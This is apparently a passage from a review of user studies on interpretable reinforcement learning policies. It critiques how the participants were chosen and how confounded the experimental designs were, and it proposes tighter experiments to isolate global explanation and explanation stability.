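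Nobody asked the clinicians to predict a decision or find a mistake. The method flagged 6.5% of patients as apparently diagnosed late and 19% of the scans as possibly unnecessary. Clinicians could have reviewed a mix of flagged and unflagged cases, without knowing which were which, to test whether the readable policy finds real errors. A second group given the ordinary records could have shown whether the policy helps doctors find those errors.

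### Who took part, and what varied

The only specialists in these studies were the nine clinicians and the eight strategy-game players, whom the researchers found through a mailing list for graduate students. Most other participants were students or people recruited online. Most of the tasks were games or simulated driving, so the studies don't show how a control engineer would read the policy of a real machine.

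None of these studies changes one of the four properties while holding the other three fixed. Replacing a network with a tree makes the computation easier to follow and also provides a global explanation. Replacing SHAP values with a causal graph changes what the explanation describes as well as its form. The highway study kept the policy fixed but varied the format, which isn't one of the four properties. The experiments by Slack and colleagues and by Lage and colleagues were more tightly controlled, but neither used reinforcement learning policies.

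Some of the missing experiments would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could isolate global explanation by giving one group a whole decision tree and another group only the path that produced each action, then asking both to predict actions in new states. The policy, the computation behind each action and the features on the path would be the same for both groups. Explanation stability is harder to isolate, because smoothing a policy's coefficients usually changes its actions too. Researchers could train two self-explaining networks, one with the stability penalty and one without, and test readers only in states where both choose the same action.
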